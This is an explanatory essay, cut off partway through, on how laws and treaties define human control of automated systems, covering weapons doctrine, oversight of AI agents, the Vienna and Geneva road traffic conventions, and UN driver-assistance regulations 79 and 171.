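# How legal texts define human control of automated systems, and whether the definitions hold as automation improves

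## What a legal requirement of human control has to specify

Laws on road vehicles, weapons and AI products often require human control of automated systems, meaning machines or software that perform tasks without step-by-step instruction. Lawmakers usually want someone who can step in and perhaps prevent harm, and someone in charge who can answer for harm that occurs anyway. The wording varies widely. Some texts require a driver who can always control the vehicle, while others require that military commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force, or that people can oversee a product while it is in use.

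Any of these wordings can fail, because the person named as controller may lack the time, information or means to control anything. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It quotes Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare, who wrote that the operator has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few operators will challenge the machine's judgement, which they see as better than their own. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, fires only on an operator's command, but the operator must give it almost at once. Human Rights Watch was arguing for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the half-second is Singer's figure, but the difficulty would remain even if operators had two seconds.

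The person in that position faces a legal risk. An article in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes a trap in which merely operating the system breaches a statutory duty of oversight, because no human could perform the duty. Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, software that carries out a task through many actions of its own. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they write that users of such agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. Firms, meanwhile, can gain from vague wording. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that where a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, a firm has an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" and explain nothing further.

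### Control, override, oversight and judgement

Drafters choose among four words that people often use interchangeably. Control is the broadest. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, take their definition from research on company boards: the capacity "to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They say people exercise control before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight afterwards or at the level of policy to detect failures, repair damage or change incentives. Engineers control a fuel injector pump by building limits into it, since the pump runs too fast for anyone to supervise. A right to appeal to a human against an automated decision is a form of oversight.

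The EU AI Act uses "oversight" in another sense. Article 14, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), concerns people who oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. On Manheim and Homewood's definitions, someone who stops a running system is exercising control. A duty of "oversight" may therefore mean reviewing past logs in one text and being ready to stop a running system in another.

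An override is a single human act that replaces or cancels what the system is doing. A person can have that power and control little else. For example, a passenger with an emergency brake can stop a train but cannot choose its speed or route. Judgement is a mental act, and *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls it more passive than control. A commander may judge carefully on Monday whether to release a weapon that will operate until Friday, and then have no way to respond if circumstances change during the week.

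### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses different terms, which became widespread through the discussion of weapons. Human Rights Watch divides robotic weapons into three groups. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires without any human input or interaction.

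These labels describe a person's position in relation to the system, but a legal duty must specify more than that. Human Rights Watch departed from its own scheme by counting some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. Official categories also differ from these labels. Human Rights Watch (2013), reviewing the US military's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, noted that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons that a human supervises. A treaty on weapons "out of the loop" would therefore apply to different weapons than a treaty on "autonomous weapon systems".

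Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to replace the spatial image of the loop with a question about cause and effect. They argue that a human in the loop works as a gate, because no output takes effect without the human's contribution, while a human on the loop works as a switch, because the system produces its output by default and the human can prevent or change it. On a well-known ten-level scale of automation, this change is one more step, from level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, to level 6, where it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The scale does not show that this step reverses the result of human silence. On Human Rights Watch's description, the Iron Dome operator is a gate. Published accounts conflict on the C-RAM, with a US Army publication describing an operator who certifies the target and Singer describing a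 veto.

One machine can also fit several labels at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. The driver has influence over emergency braking only if the design lets them adjust the trigger settings beforehand. Calling the whole car "human on the loop" would therefore be wrong for two of the three functions. Someone who approves every decision without thinking is still a gate, so even a correct label doesn't establish that the person can do the job.

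### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control", which many people now use for a human role that is more than nominal, came from Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal controls over weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to an inconsistency in UK policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors as only a small technical step away, and as lawful if the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack with a positive action.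 Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Governments and campaigners soon took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in UN talks on autonomous weapons, and critics called it vague. Article 36 (2016) answered that the openness was deliberate. It argued that few people accept a machine applying force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the signal, without being aware of what is happening, does not have control in any substantive sense. Control must therefore require more than pressing a button on cue, and the word "meaningful" showed that states would have to define how much more. "Appropriate" or "sufficient" would have needed the same definition. This is a fair defence of the phrase as a slogan for negotiators, but it doesn't give courts or engineers the definition they need.

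### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting from a severe phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both conditions from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

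Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Following Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they require that the system would have behaved accordingly if the facts or reasons had been different, so good results alone are not enough. They give the example of an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies. Someone then noticed that it was detecting snow in the background, which meant it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

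The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Collision avoidance on airliners illustrates the tracking and tracing conditions. The equipment steers an aircraft out of danger and coordinates with the other aircraft. In a split-second emergency the pilot defers to it by default, but may override it, for instance when the other pilot is plainly ignoring their instruction. Suppose the equipment works only if both pilots comply. If the other pilot turned the wrong way, it would keep steering towards a collision. The equipment alone then fails the tracking condition, although equipment and pilot together may satisfy it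 if the pilot can see the problem and override in time. Tracing depends on who knows about this limitation. If the pilot learned of it in training and accepts the duty to watch for it, the outcome traces to the pilot. If the manufacturer knew and left it out of the manual, the outcome traces to the manufacturer. If the designers relied on pilots to notice and the pilots relied on the equipment, nobody satisfies the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

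On this account, control need not be close in time or space to the effect, so a system may act with no human present and still be under meaningful human control. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that a commander who follows proper targeting procedures before launch has enough control, but Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists on a human decision close to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's principle but doubt that it works under present conditions, because a commander may be unable to assess everything the procedure demands.

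As a legal standard, the two conditions are incomplete because they don't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send this draft, from more distant ones, a distinction that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up. An assistant can follow the first kind perfectly and still defeat the user's purpose in wanting the draft. Wrongdoing is also possible when a system meets both conditions, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon. Control in this sense ensures that someone can be held responsible, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

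### Six questions to put to a text

A drafter has to turn these ideas into duties that someone can check. The table lists six questions about an invented rule for a container port: "A human supervisor shall keep control of automated cranes at all times."

| Question | What the rule leaves open | An answer that an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls? | The operator, the shift manager or the manufacturer | A trained operator on duty at the terminal |
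| What is controlled? | Each lift, each crane or the day's plan | Each lift |
| By what means? | A stop button, a joystick or settings | A stop button, and a speed limit fixed before the shift |
| In what time? | Seconds, or the end of the shift | Before the container can reach a person below |
| With what knowledge? | A status light or a full view | Live pictures of the landing area, and alarms that name the fault |
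| What happens if the human does nothing? | The crane continues or stops | The crane stops unless the operator confirms that the area is clear |

A legal requirement has to specify what the human controls, which is easy to overlook. UNIDIR observed in 2014 that people had begun to repeat "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". Without them, the phrase could refer to control over a weapon, some of its functions or a single strike. Article 36 also feared that the meaning of "attack" would expand. If a week-long mission counts as one attack, one approval covers everything in it. Manheim and Homewood show that the boundary of a system is partly a choice. A factory line with a human inspector can be described as an automated process under outside oversight, or as one larger system with a human in the loop.

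*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three means of control: limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration of use; measures that shape the environment, such as keeping civilians out; and arrangements for a human to supervise and intervene. Only the third requires a person to monitor the weapon while it operates. Limits set in advance date back at least to the Hague Convention of 1907, which restricted how long unanchored sea mines could stay active.

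An overseer's knowledge and means of intervening depend on each other. Passi and Singh note that a pause button is useless to a user who cannot tell what an agent has done or when to press it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A statute can prescribe equipment and information fairly directly, but a rule about the machine cannot ensure that overseers are alert and willing to act, because that depends on shift lengths, workload and what happens to an employee who stops the production line.

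### Two tests

The answers on time and on default behaviour allow some simple arithmetic. The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. A person can use it only if:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time budget

Suppose the port gives its operator a stop button and lets the cranes run unless the operator presses it. Someone walks under a descending container, which would strike them in 6 seconds. The crane needs 2 seconds to halt, so the operator has 4 seconds to respond. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice, 1.5 to understand the danger, 0.5 to decide and 1 to press the button. That adds up to 4.5 seconds, so the person the rule puts in control would stop the crane half a second too late. A better alarm that saves one second brings the total to 3.5, which is fast enough when this operator is alert, but a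 tired operator or one watching another screen would still be too slow. Halving the crane's speed would give the operator at least 10 seconds, and a fence around the landing area might remove the emergency altogether. The calculation should use the times of a slow but ordinary operator, because an average obscures the slow responses in which people get hurt.

For some functions, such as emergency braking in Baum and Laux's example, no human will ever pass a test of control. Only the person who sets the braking limits beforehand has any influence. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement in a running system only if that person can inspect the results and revise the limits.

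A port could avoid the race by making the operator a gate, so that each crane waits for approval. Time then matters less for safety, and the number of approvals becomes the constraint:

reviewers needed = decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

Eight cranes that each make 30 lifts an hour produce 240 decisions an hour. At half a minute per check, the port needs 240 × 0.5 ÷ 60 = 2 reviewers. With only one on duty, either the reviewer spends 15 seconds on each lift or the cranes stand idle. The employer will notice idle cranes sooner than hurried checks. Two reviewers is a minimum, because it assumes that lifts arrive evenly and that nobody takes a break. If the port expands to 720 lifts an hour, it needs six reviewers, even if the wording of its legal duty stays the same.

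Article 36 made this point about weapons in 2013, writing that control ceases to be meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. Passi and Singh describe an opposing commercial pressure, which is that an agent loses much of its practical value if its user must review every action. The usual compromise is to send only doubtful cases to a human. If software flags one lift in twenty, the busy port has 36 checks an hour, about 18 minutes' work for one person. The other 684 lifts go ahead with no human decision, and whoever defined "doubtful" has control over them.

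## Road traffic conventions and the driver who must always be able to control the vehicle

The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 set the basic international rules for driving on public roads. Both require a vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. When carmakers began to sell cars that could brake and steer by themselves, governments had to decide whether this requirement allowed such cars.

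The treaties bind governments rather than motorists. Article 3 of the Vienna Convention requires each party to bring its national rules of the road into line with the treaty "in substance", though it need not attach a penalty to every breach. Police and courts apply the national rules, so the treaty's wording on control mainly limits what a government may permit. Because the treaty requires a driver who can control the vehicle, a country that lets cars drive themselves may be breaching its obligations to the other parties.

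The official register lists 91 parties to the United Nations' Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic*, but the United States, China and Japan are not among them. The United States belongs only to the Geneva Convention, which the Vienna Convention replaces between countries that have joined both. Norway ratified the Vienna Convention in 1985 with a reservation against Article 8(5), so it never accepted that paragraph's duty of control under the treaty.

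### The driver of 1949 and 1968

Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949) requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Article 10 requires drivers to keep their vehicle's speed under control at all times and to slow down or stop whenever circumstances require it, particularly in poor visibility. Article 4 defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road, or who is in "actual physical control" of them.

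No car on sale in 1949 could steer itself, so the duty makes most sense as a guard against failures the drafters knew, such as a drunk or sleeping driver, a load that makes the vehicle unmanageable, or a horse left to wander. The part of the sentence about animals also shows that a driver did not have to produce every movement. A horse will keep to the road and step around a ditch unprompted, and its driver met the duty by being able to direct it.

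The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) repeats the duty in Article 8(5) and adds that drivers must have the necessary physical and mental ability, be in a fit condition to drive, and have the knowledge and skill needed to drive the vehicle. A later amendment requires them to minimise any activity other than driving. The 1968 text also shortens the definition of a driver to any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals, omitting the phrase about physical control.

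Article 13(1) of the Vienna Convention is stricter than Article 8(5), which requires a driver to be "able to control" the vehicle. A driver can have this ability without using it at a given moment. Article 13(1) requires the driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances" and to be in a position at all times to perform every manoeuvre required. The driver must also keep to a speed that allows them to stop within the distance they can see ahead and short of any foreseeable obstruction.

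That last rule comes close to a time budget, and it allows a calculation:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second and its driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, it travels about 42 metres before braking and 55 metres while braking, or 97 metres in total. In fog that hides everything beyond 80 metres, this driver is breaking the rule even if the road turns out to be clear. If the car instead steers and brakes itself, and the person behind the wheel would need 4 seconds to look up and take over, the car needs 166 metres to stop with the person's reaction time but might need only 60 with the system's. The legality of the car's speed in fog depends on whose reaction time counts, which the drafters of 1968 had no reason to specify.

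### How driver assistance came into conflict with the treaty

Driver assistance systems steer, brake or accelerate while the driver must keep watching and remains responsible. Emergency braking is a difficult case because, as in Baum and Laux's example, the car may brake before anyone could intervene. During that second, the driver is hardly "able to control" it in the ordinary sense.

The UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) is responsible for the traffic conventions, while its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes technical rules for vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these rules, the principle that a driver must always be fully in control gradually became less compatible with the technology WP.29 was regulating. A government could approve a car under one agreement even though its use was legally doubtful under another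 treaty.

In June 2013, OICA, the international association of carmakers, told WP.29 that the words "at all times be able to control" had raised doubts about modern assistance systems, and it proposed new wording. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) summarises that proposal. Germany proposed its own revision. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2013) states more bluntly that such systems would currently conflict with the treaty. Belgium, France, Italy, Sweden and the United States submitted another paper. WP.29 then invited Germany and the carmakers to write a joint proposal for WP.1.

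The result was a new paragraph, Article 8(5bis), which the UN Secretary-General circulated on 23 September 2014. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*, an amendment to the Vienna Convention is deemed accepted unless a third of the parties reject it or call for a conference within twelve months, and it enters into force six months later. Article 8(5bis) therefore took effect in March 2016.

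### The "or" in Article 8(5bis)

The paragraph treats "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven" as consistent with Articles 8(5) and 13(1) if they meet the international technical rules for vehicles and their equipment, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

Meeting either condition is enough, so a system that meets the technical rules passes even if the driver cannot override it. For approved systems, the treaty no longer guarantees that a human can intervene. Any such guarantee has to come from the technical regulations, which WP.29 can amend without seeking agreement from the parties to the Vienna Convention. When WP.29 changes its rules on steering or braking systems, it also changes what counts under the treaty as compatible with a driver's control.

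This arrangement has a practical justification. A driver who could easily cancel emergency braking might do so in panic, and engineers are better placed than treaty negotiators to decide how hard a driver should have to press a pedal to cancel it. But the arrangement makes a treaty duty depend on a second set of documents, with different parties and a different purpose.

The override route sets very few requirements for the equipment, and none concerning how much time the driver has, what warning the car gives or whether the driver understands what the system is doing. An unapproved braking system that acts 0.6 seconds before a collision arguably passes if the driver can turn it off in a menu before leaving home, even though no driver could stop it once it had started to brake. An off switch can even add risk, because a driver who turns off automatic steering halfway round a bend must take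 over at once.

Article 8(5bis) also shifted the test from the driver to the equipment. It did not change the driver's own duties, including the one in Article 8(5). If a driver falls asleep while an approved system keeps the car in its lane, the car conforms to the treaty but the driver does not meet its standard for drivers. The driver must still control the vehicle, but the treaty no longer ensures that the driver has the means to do so. This is an early version of the "moral crumple zone" that Passi and Singh describe among users of AI agents.

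### Article 34bis, clause by clause

Article 8(5bis) assumed that a human was driving. Cars that drive themselves for long stretches, perhaps with nobody inside, raised a more basic problem because the convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland proposed an answer in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), a document of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which includes both WP.1 and WP.29. WP.1 adopted the text that September, and it entered into force on 14 July 2022. The text that the UK government laid before Parliament in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) has the same wording as the proposal, so the proposal's memorandum is a good guide to what the drafters intended.

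The new article begins with "the requirement that every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", which comes from Article 8(1). The new article does not mention the duty in Article 8(5) to be able to control the vehicle, or the stricter one in Article 13(1), although Article 8(5bis) had named both. The omission could mean that a driver's duties lapse when there is no person to perform them, or that they survive and each country must decide who or what fulfils them. The Department for Transport takes the second view, writing that countries can set domestic requirements to ensure that someone or something still fulfils a driver's normal duties.

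Under Article 34bis, the requirement for a driver "is deemed to be satisfied", so the treaty treats it as met even if the vehicle has no driver. Deeming is a drafting technique in which the law treats something as true for a stated purpose, whether or not it is. For instance, a statute may deem a letter delivered three days after posting, so that nobody can escape a deadline by leaving it unopened. Article 34bis does not make the software a driver. The definition of a driver still begins with "any person", and Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal portal, prints it unchanged alongside the new definitions.

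The drafters deemed the requirement satisfied, which left the rest of the treaty unchanged. If they had redefined "driver" to include software, the articles on driving licences, physical fitness and hand-held phones would have applied to a computer. If they had deleted the requirement, it would no longer have applied to ordinary cars either. In its memorandum, UNECE defends deeming as an approach that "respects the Convention's substantive requirements".

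Article 34bis has effect only "while the vehicle is using an automated driving system". The memorandum stresses that having a system fitted is not enough. Once the system stops driving, the treaty again requires a driver who is fit and able to control the car, even if the person due to take over on a motorway has fallen asleep. Article 34bis contains no rule for the seconds during the handover, which is left to technical and national law.

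Two definitions determine which systems qualify. An automated driving system is a vehicle system that uses hardware and software "to exercise dynamic control of a vehicle on a sustained basis". Dynamic control means performing "all the real-time operational and tactical functions" that driving involves. These functions include steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events in traffic, and planning and signalling manoeuvres.

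"All" excludes driver assistance, because a system that relies on a human to watch the road performs only some of the functions. "Sustained" excludes emergency braking, which acts only briefly. The drafters also corrected the French version, replacing *ininterrompue* (uninterrupted) with *prolongée* (prolonged), which makes it easier to include a system that drives for an hour and then returns the task to a person. "Operational and tactical" are terms from driving research. Operational functions include holding the lane, and tactical ones include deciding when to overtake. The definition leaves out a third level, usually called strategic, which includes choosing the destination, so a passenger who names an address is not exercising dynamic control.

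The treaty now uses "control" both for what a person must be able to exercise, in Article 8(5), and for what a machine does, in the new definitions.

The system must comply with two bodies of law. The first is domestic technical regulations and any applicable international instrument on vehicles and their parts. According to the memorandum, "domestic" refers to the country where the car is being used, and the international instruments include the 1958 and 1998 agreements on vehicle regulations. The second is "domestic legislation governing operation", under which a country may add its own requirements, such as a licensed operator or a ban on certain roads.

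Neither condition sets a minimum standard. A country could require a trained supervisor for every car, one supervisor for fifty cars, or none. But it apparently needs some rules to rely on the article, because the final sentence limits the article's effect to territory where the relevant regulations and legislation apply. The article also leaves unclear whether an approved car still "complies" when a software fault makes it break a technical rule. A strict reader could conclude that the car has no driver, real or deemed, until someone repairs it. The memorandum links compliance to the law behind type approval and self-certification, which suggests that certification would normally be enough.

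That final sentence also limits the effect of Article 34bis to the territory of the country whose rules apply. A car that lawfully drives itself in one country may therefore need a human driver once it crosses the border, even if the road and the software are the same. The drafters wanted no party to have to accept automated driving, or act to prevent it, merely because another party allows it. This limit is unusual in a convention whose main purpose is to let people drive across borders. Under Article 3, parties must generally admit foreign vehicles and drivers that meet the treaty's conditions.

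### Whether the older wording already allowed automation

Some lawyers and governments never accepted that the older texts prevented automated driving. *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014), by the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith, argues that a human who can intervene in the vehicle's operation probably satisfies the Geneva Convention's duty to be able to control it. The wording gives this argument some support, because it requires only the ability to control the vehicle, and the carter with a self-steering horse had no more than that. Article 8 of the Convention also leaves the number of drivers in a convoy to domestic regulations, so the drafters allowed some flexibility in matching drivers to vehicles.

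The UK Department for Transport went further, stating that both conventions were already flexible enough for the safe use of automated vehicles and that Article 34bis was "merely clarificatory". WP.1 had itself tried to interpret the conventions before they were amended. In March 2017 it discussed a draft "common understanding" of how the two treaties apply to automated driving functions, according to NRSO's *UNECE* (2017), a notice from a Greek road safety observatory.

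Smith's argument is persuasive for a car with an alert person at the wheel. It is weaker when that person is asleep, because someone who cannot wake in time has no present ability to control the car. An empty car has nobody with that ability, unless a remote operator counts. Both treaties define a driver as a person, and the Geneva definition refers to "actual physical control", which fits a passive passenger poorly. The conduct of governments is also evidence against Smith's argument. Germany probably would not have asked for a revision in 2013 if it had thought the text was clear, and the eight governments behind Article 34bis wrote that they wanted "greater levels of legal certainty".

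The disagreement still matters because nobody has amended the Geneva Convention. Countries bound by the 1949 text can rely on the same meaning if Article 34bis only clarified what the words always meant, but not if it created a new permission. The UK said there had been no pressure among the parties to change the Geneva text. This may be because they consider it flexible enough, or because no other party has yet had a reason to complain about a driverless car.

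### The objection to deeming

Critics can fairly object that Article 34bis keeps the word "driver" but drops what it meant. In the 1968 convention, a driver was a fit and skilled person who had the vehicle under control and could stop within the distance they could see. Article 34bis treats the requirement for such a person as met even when the car is empty. The six questions from the container port show how much of the definition now lies outside the treaty.

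| Question | Original duties in Articles 8 and 13 | Article 8(5bis) | Article 34bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls? | A human driver | A human driver, with a system's help | The automated driving system |
| What is controlled? | The vehicle, in every manoeuvre | The vehicle, which the system influences | All real-time functions needed to move the vehicle |
| By what means? | Not specified | An override or off switch, unless the system meets the technical rules | Left to technical and national rules |
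| In what time? | At all times, with room to stop within the visible distance | Not specified | Left to technical and national rules |
| With what knowledge? | The knowledge and skill needed to drive | Not specified | Left to technical and national rules |
| What happens if the human does nothing? | The driver fails in the duty | Not specified | The system keeps driving |

A defender of the article can reply that the purpose of requiring a driver was always to ensure that certain tasks were done. These were watching the road, reacting and signaling, which are exactly the tasks listed in the definition of dynamic control. On this view, the rule required a human driver because only a human could do them in 1968, and a machine that performs them all gives other road users what the rule was meant to give them.

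The reply works if the aim is to prevent harm, but it does less to ensure that someone can answer for it. Article 34bis does not identify anyone who would meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Other parts of the treaty still assume there is a responsible person. Article 3 obliges governments to help each other trace the registered keeper of a vehicle after an accident, or when its driver has seriously broken traffic rules and is liable to important penalties. If an automated car runs a red light abroad without hitting anyone, there may be no driver who has broken the rules and is liable to such penalties.

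National law can fill the gap by making a manufacturer, an owner or a licensed operator responsible, and the Department for Transport expected countries to do something similar. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the treaty than to the legal system of a country that has legislated carefully. But Article 34bis does not require a country to make anyone responsible, so a country can meet its terms without filling the gap.

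The legal position of the person in the driving seat is also uncertain. A "driver" must still minimise other activities, but Article 34bis does not settle whether someone in that seat is a driver while the system drives. WP.1 addressed the practical side in a resolution in September 2022, two months after the article took effect. CLEPA's *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules*, a notice from the European association of car parts suppliers, describes the resolution, which concerns when people may do other things while an automated system exercises dynamic control. It covers, among other things, the transition demand, the signal that the human must take back the driving, which should come with sufficient lead time. The resolution is a reference for governments, manufacturers and drivers and does not amend the treaty.

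### The planned treaty on automated vehicles in traffic

WP.1 is also working on a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic, which could deal with the border problem directly. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) gives the expert group's timetable. The group planned to assess the road safety challenges by May 2022 and then examine how an instrument could complement the 1949 and 1968 conventions. It planned to recommend a type of instrument and its scope by December 2022, and to draft a first set of provisions for automated vehicles in international traffic by May 2023. The deadlines were subject to change, and the group noted that the technology was at an early stage.

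The work ran well past those dates. UNECE's *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a meeting for 9 December 2025, more than two and a half years after the first draft was planned. UNECE's *Session Program* (2026) lists a WP.1 session for 14 to 18 September 2026. Neither timetable records a decision, and the instrument still appears to be in preparation in late 2026.

Technical regulation has moved faster than the traffic conventions. On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted its first global safety regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will then be able to design cars to common international rules, but under Article 34bis each country will still decide whether those cars may use its roads without a human driver.

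## UN rules on driver assistance and control defined as attention

The Vienna Convention accepts any assistance system that meets the international technical rules, so those rules largely determine what a driver's control means in a car that steers itself. UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, and UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed together for long periods. Both leave the driver responsible for what the car does. Regulation 79 uses hands on the wheel to check that the driver is meeting that responsibility, and Regulation 171 uses both hands and eyes.

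### Hands on the wheel under Regulation 79

Regulation 79 lets a car help with steering only if the driver can override it at any time by a deliberate action. It sorts automatic steering into lettered categories. Category A covers parking and other manoeuvres at very low speed, B1 covers keeping the car in its lane, and C covers lane changes ordered by the driver. Systems in category B2 would keep the car in its lane for extended periods without further confirmation from the driver, and those in E would choose manoeuvres themselves. For years the regulation defined B2 and E but set no requirements for them, so manufacturers could not get such systems approved.

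A B1 system must show a visual warning once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 15 seconds, and add a sound after 30. If the driver still does not respond, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds. If the driver had fallen asleep, nobody would then be steering the moving car. A driver can also satisfy the rule by holding the wheel while reading a phone.

Regulation 171 builds on Regulation 79 but no longer confines lane-changing systems to motorways, according to ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology. Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that any system with B2 or E functions should meet the amended Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

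### A driver who is always in charge

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) entered into force on 22 September 2024. It defines "dynamic control" in almost the same words as the Vienna Convention. But under Article 34bis of the Convention, an automated driving system exercises dynamic control, while under Regulation 171 only the driver is in charge of it and the system assists. The law could therefore treat the system as in control of one car and the driver as in control of another, even when both cars make the same turn.

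The driver also has to make up for the system's shortcomings. The drafters recognised that a car might not follow every country's traffic rules during a manoeuvre, because the rules are complex and vary widely. They wrote that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". Article 34bis uses deeming in the same way.

The introduction to the regulation warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less closely. The regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver.

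### Hands, eyes and seconds

Regulation 171 defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. The system checks for two physical signs. Drivers are "motorically" disengaged when they have taken their hands off the steering control, and visually disengaged when their gaze or head points away from every area relevant to the driving task at that moment. The manufacturer specifies those areas, but they can never include the dashboard or instrument panel.

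The original version sets these outer limits for speeds above 10 km/h:

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the system confirms that the driver is not visually disengaged | After 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 10 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
| Alert to take direct control | No separate deadline | 5 seconds after the stronger request |
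| Car begins its response to an unavailable driver | 10 seconds after the stronger request | 10 seconds after the stronger request |
| Longest total | 25 or 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

A manufacturer may start at a later stage or skip stages. With the longest delays allowed, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 139 metres before it prompts the driver to look up, and 500 metres before it begins to stop automatically.

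If the driver is unavailable, the car must respond by bringing itself to a safe stop, which is much better than simply switching the system off. A car with driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when that is possible and safe. After more than one such response, the driver must not be able to reactivate the system until the car is next started.

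Five seconds is still a long time to look away, since a study hosted by the European Commission reports that glances away from the road of more than two seconds significantly increase crash risk. That figure comes from drivers using a phone or an in-vehicle device, usually with their eyes turned down, so it does not apply directly to a car that keeps steering and braking. A five-second glance may do no harm while the assistance works, but if it fails during the glance, the driver is no better able to react than any driver looking at a phone.

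The rule for looking back is also lenient. A return glance must last long enough for the situation, but the fixed minimum is 200 milliseconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.3 would have their eyes off the road 94 per cent of the time without reaching the five-second limit. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy against such repeated glances but leaves the design to them.

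Regulation 171 provides no way yet to deal with a driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else. Its introduction acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", so in practice the regulation defines attention as a position of the hands and head.

### Taking over from the system

The override rules are more precise than anything in the traffic conventions. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time. If the driver brakes harder than the system, it loses control of speed and may not resume it until the driver takes a separate action. Pressing the accelerator also overrides the system's speed control, but the system resumes it afterwards. Turning the steering wheel overrides automatic steering, and the force needed may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the effort of lifting five kilograms.

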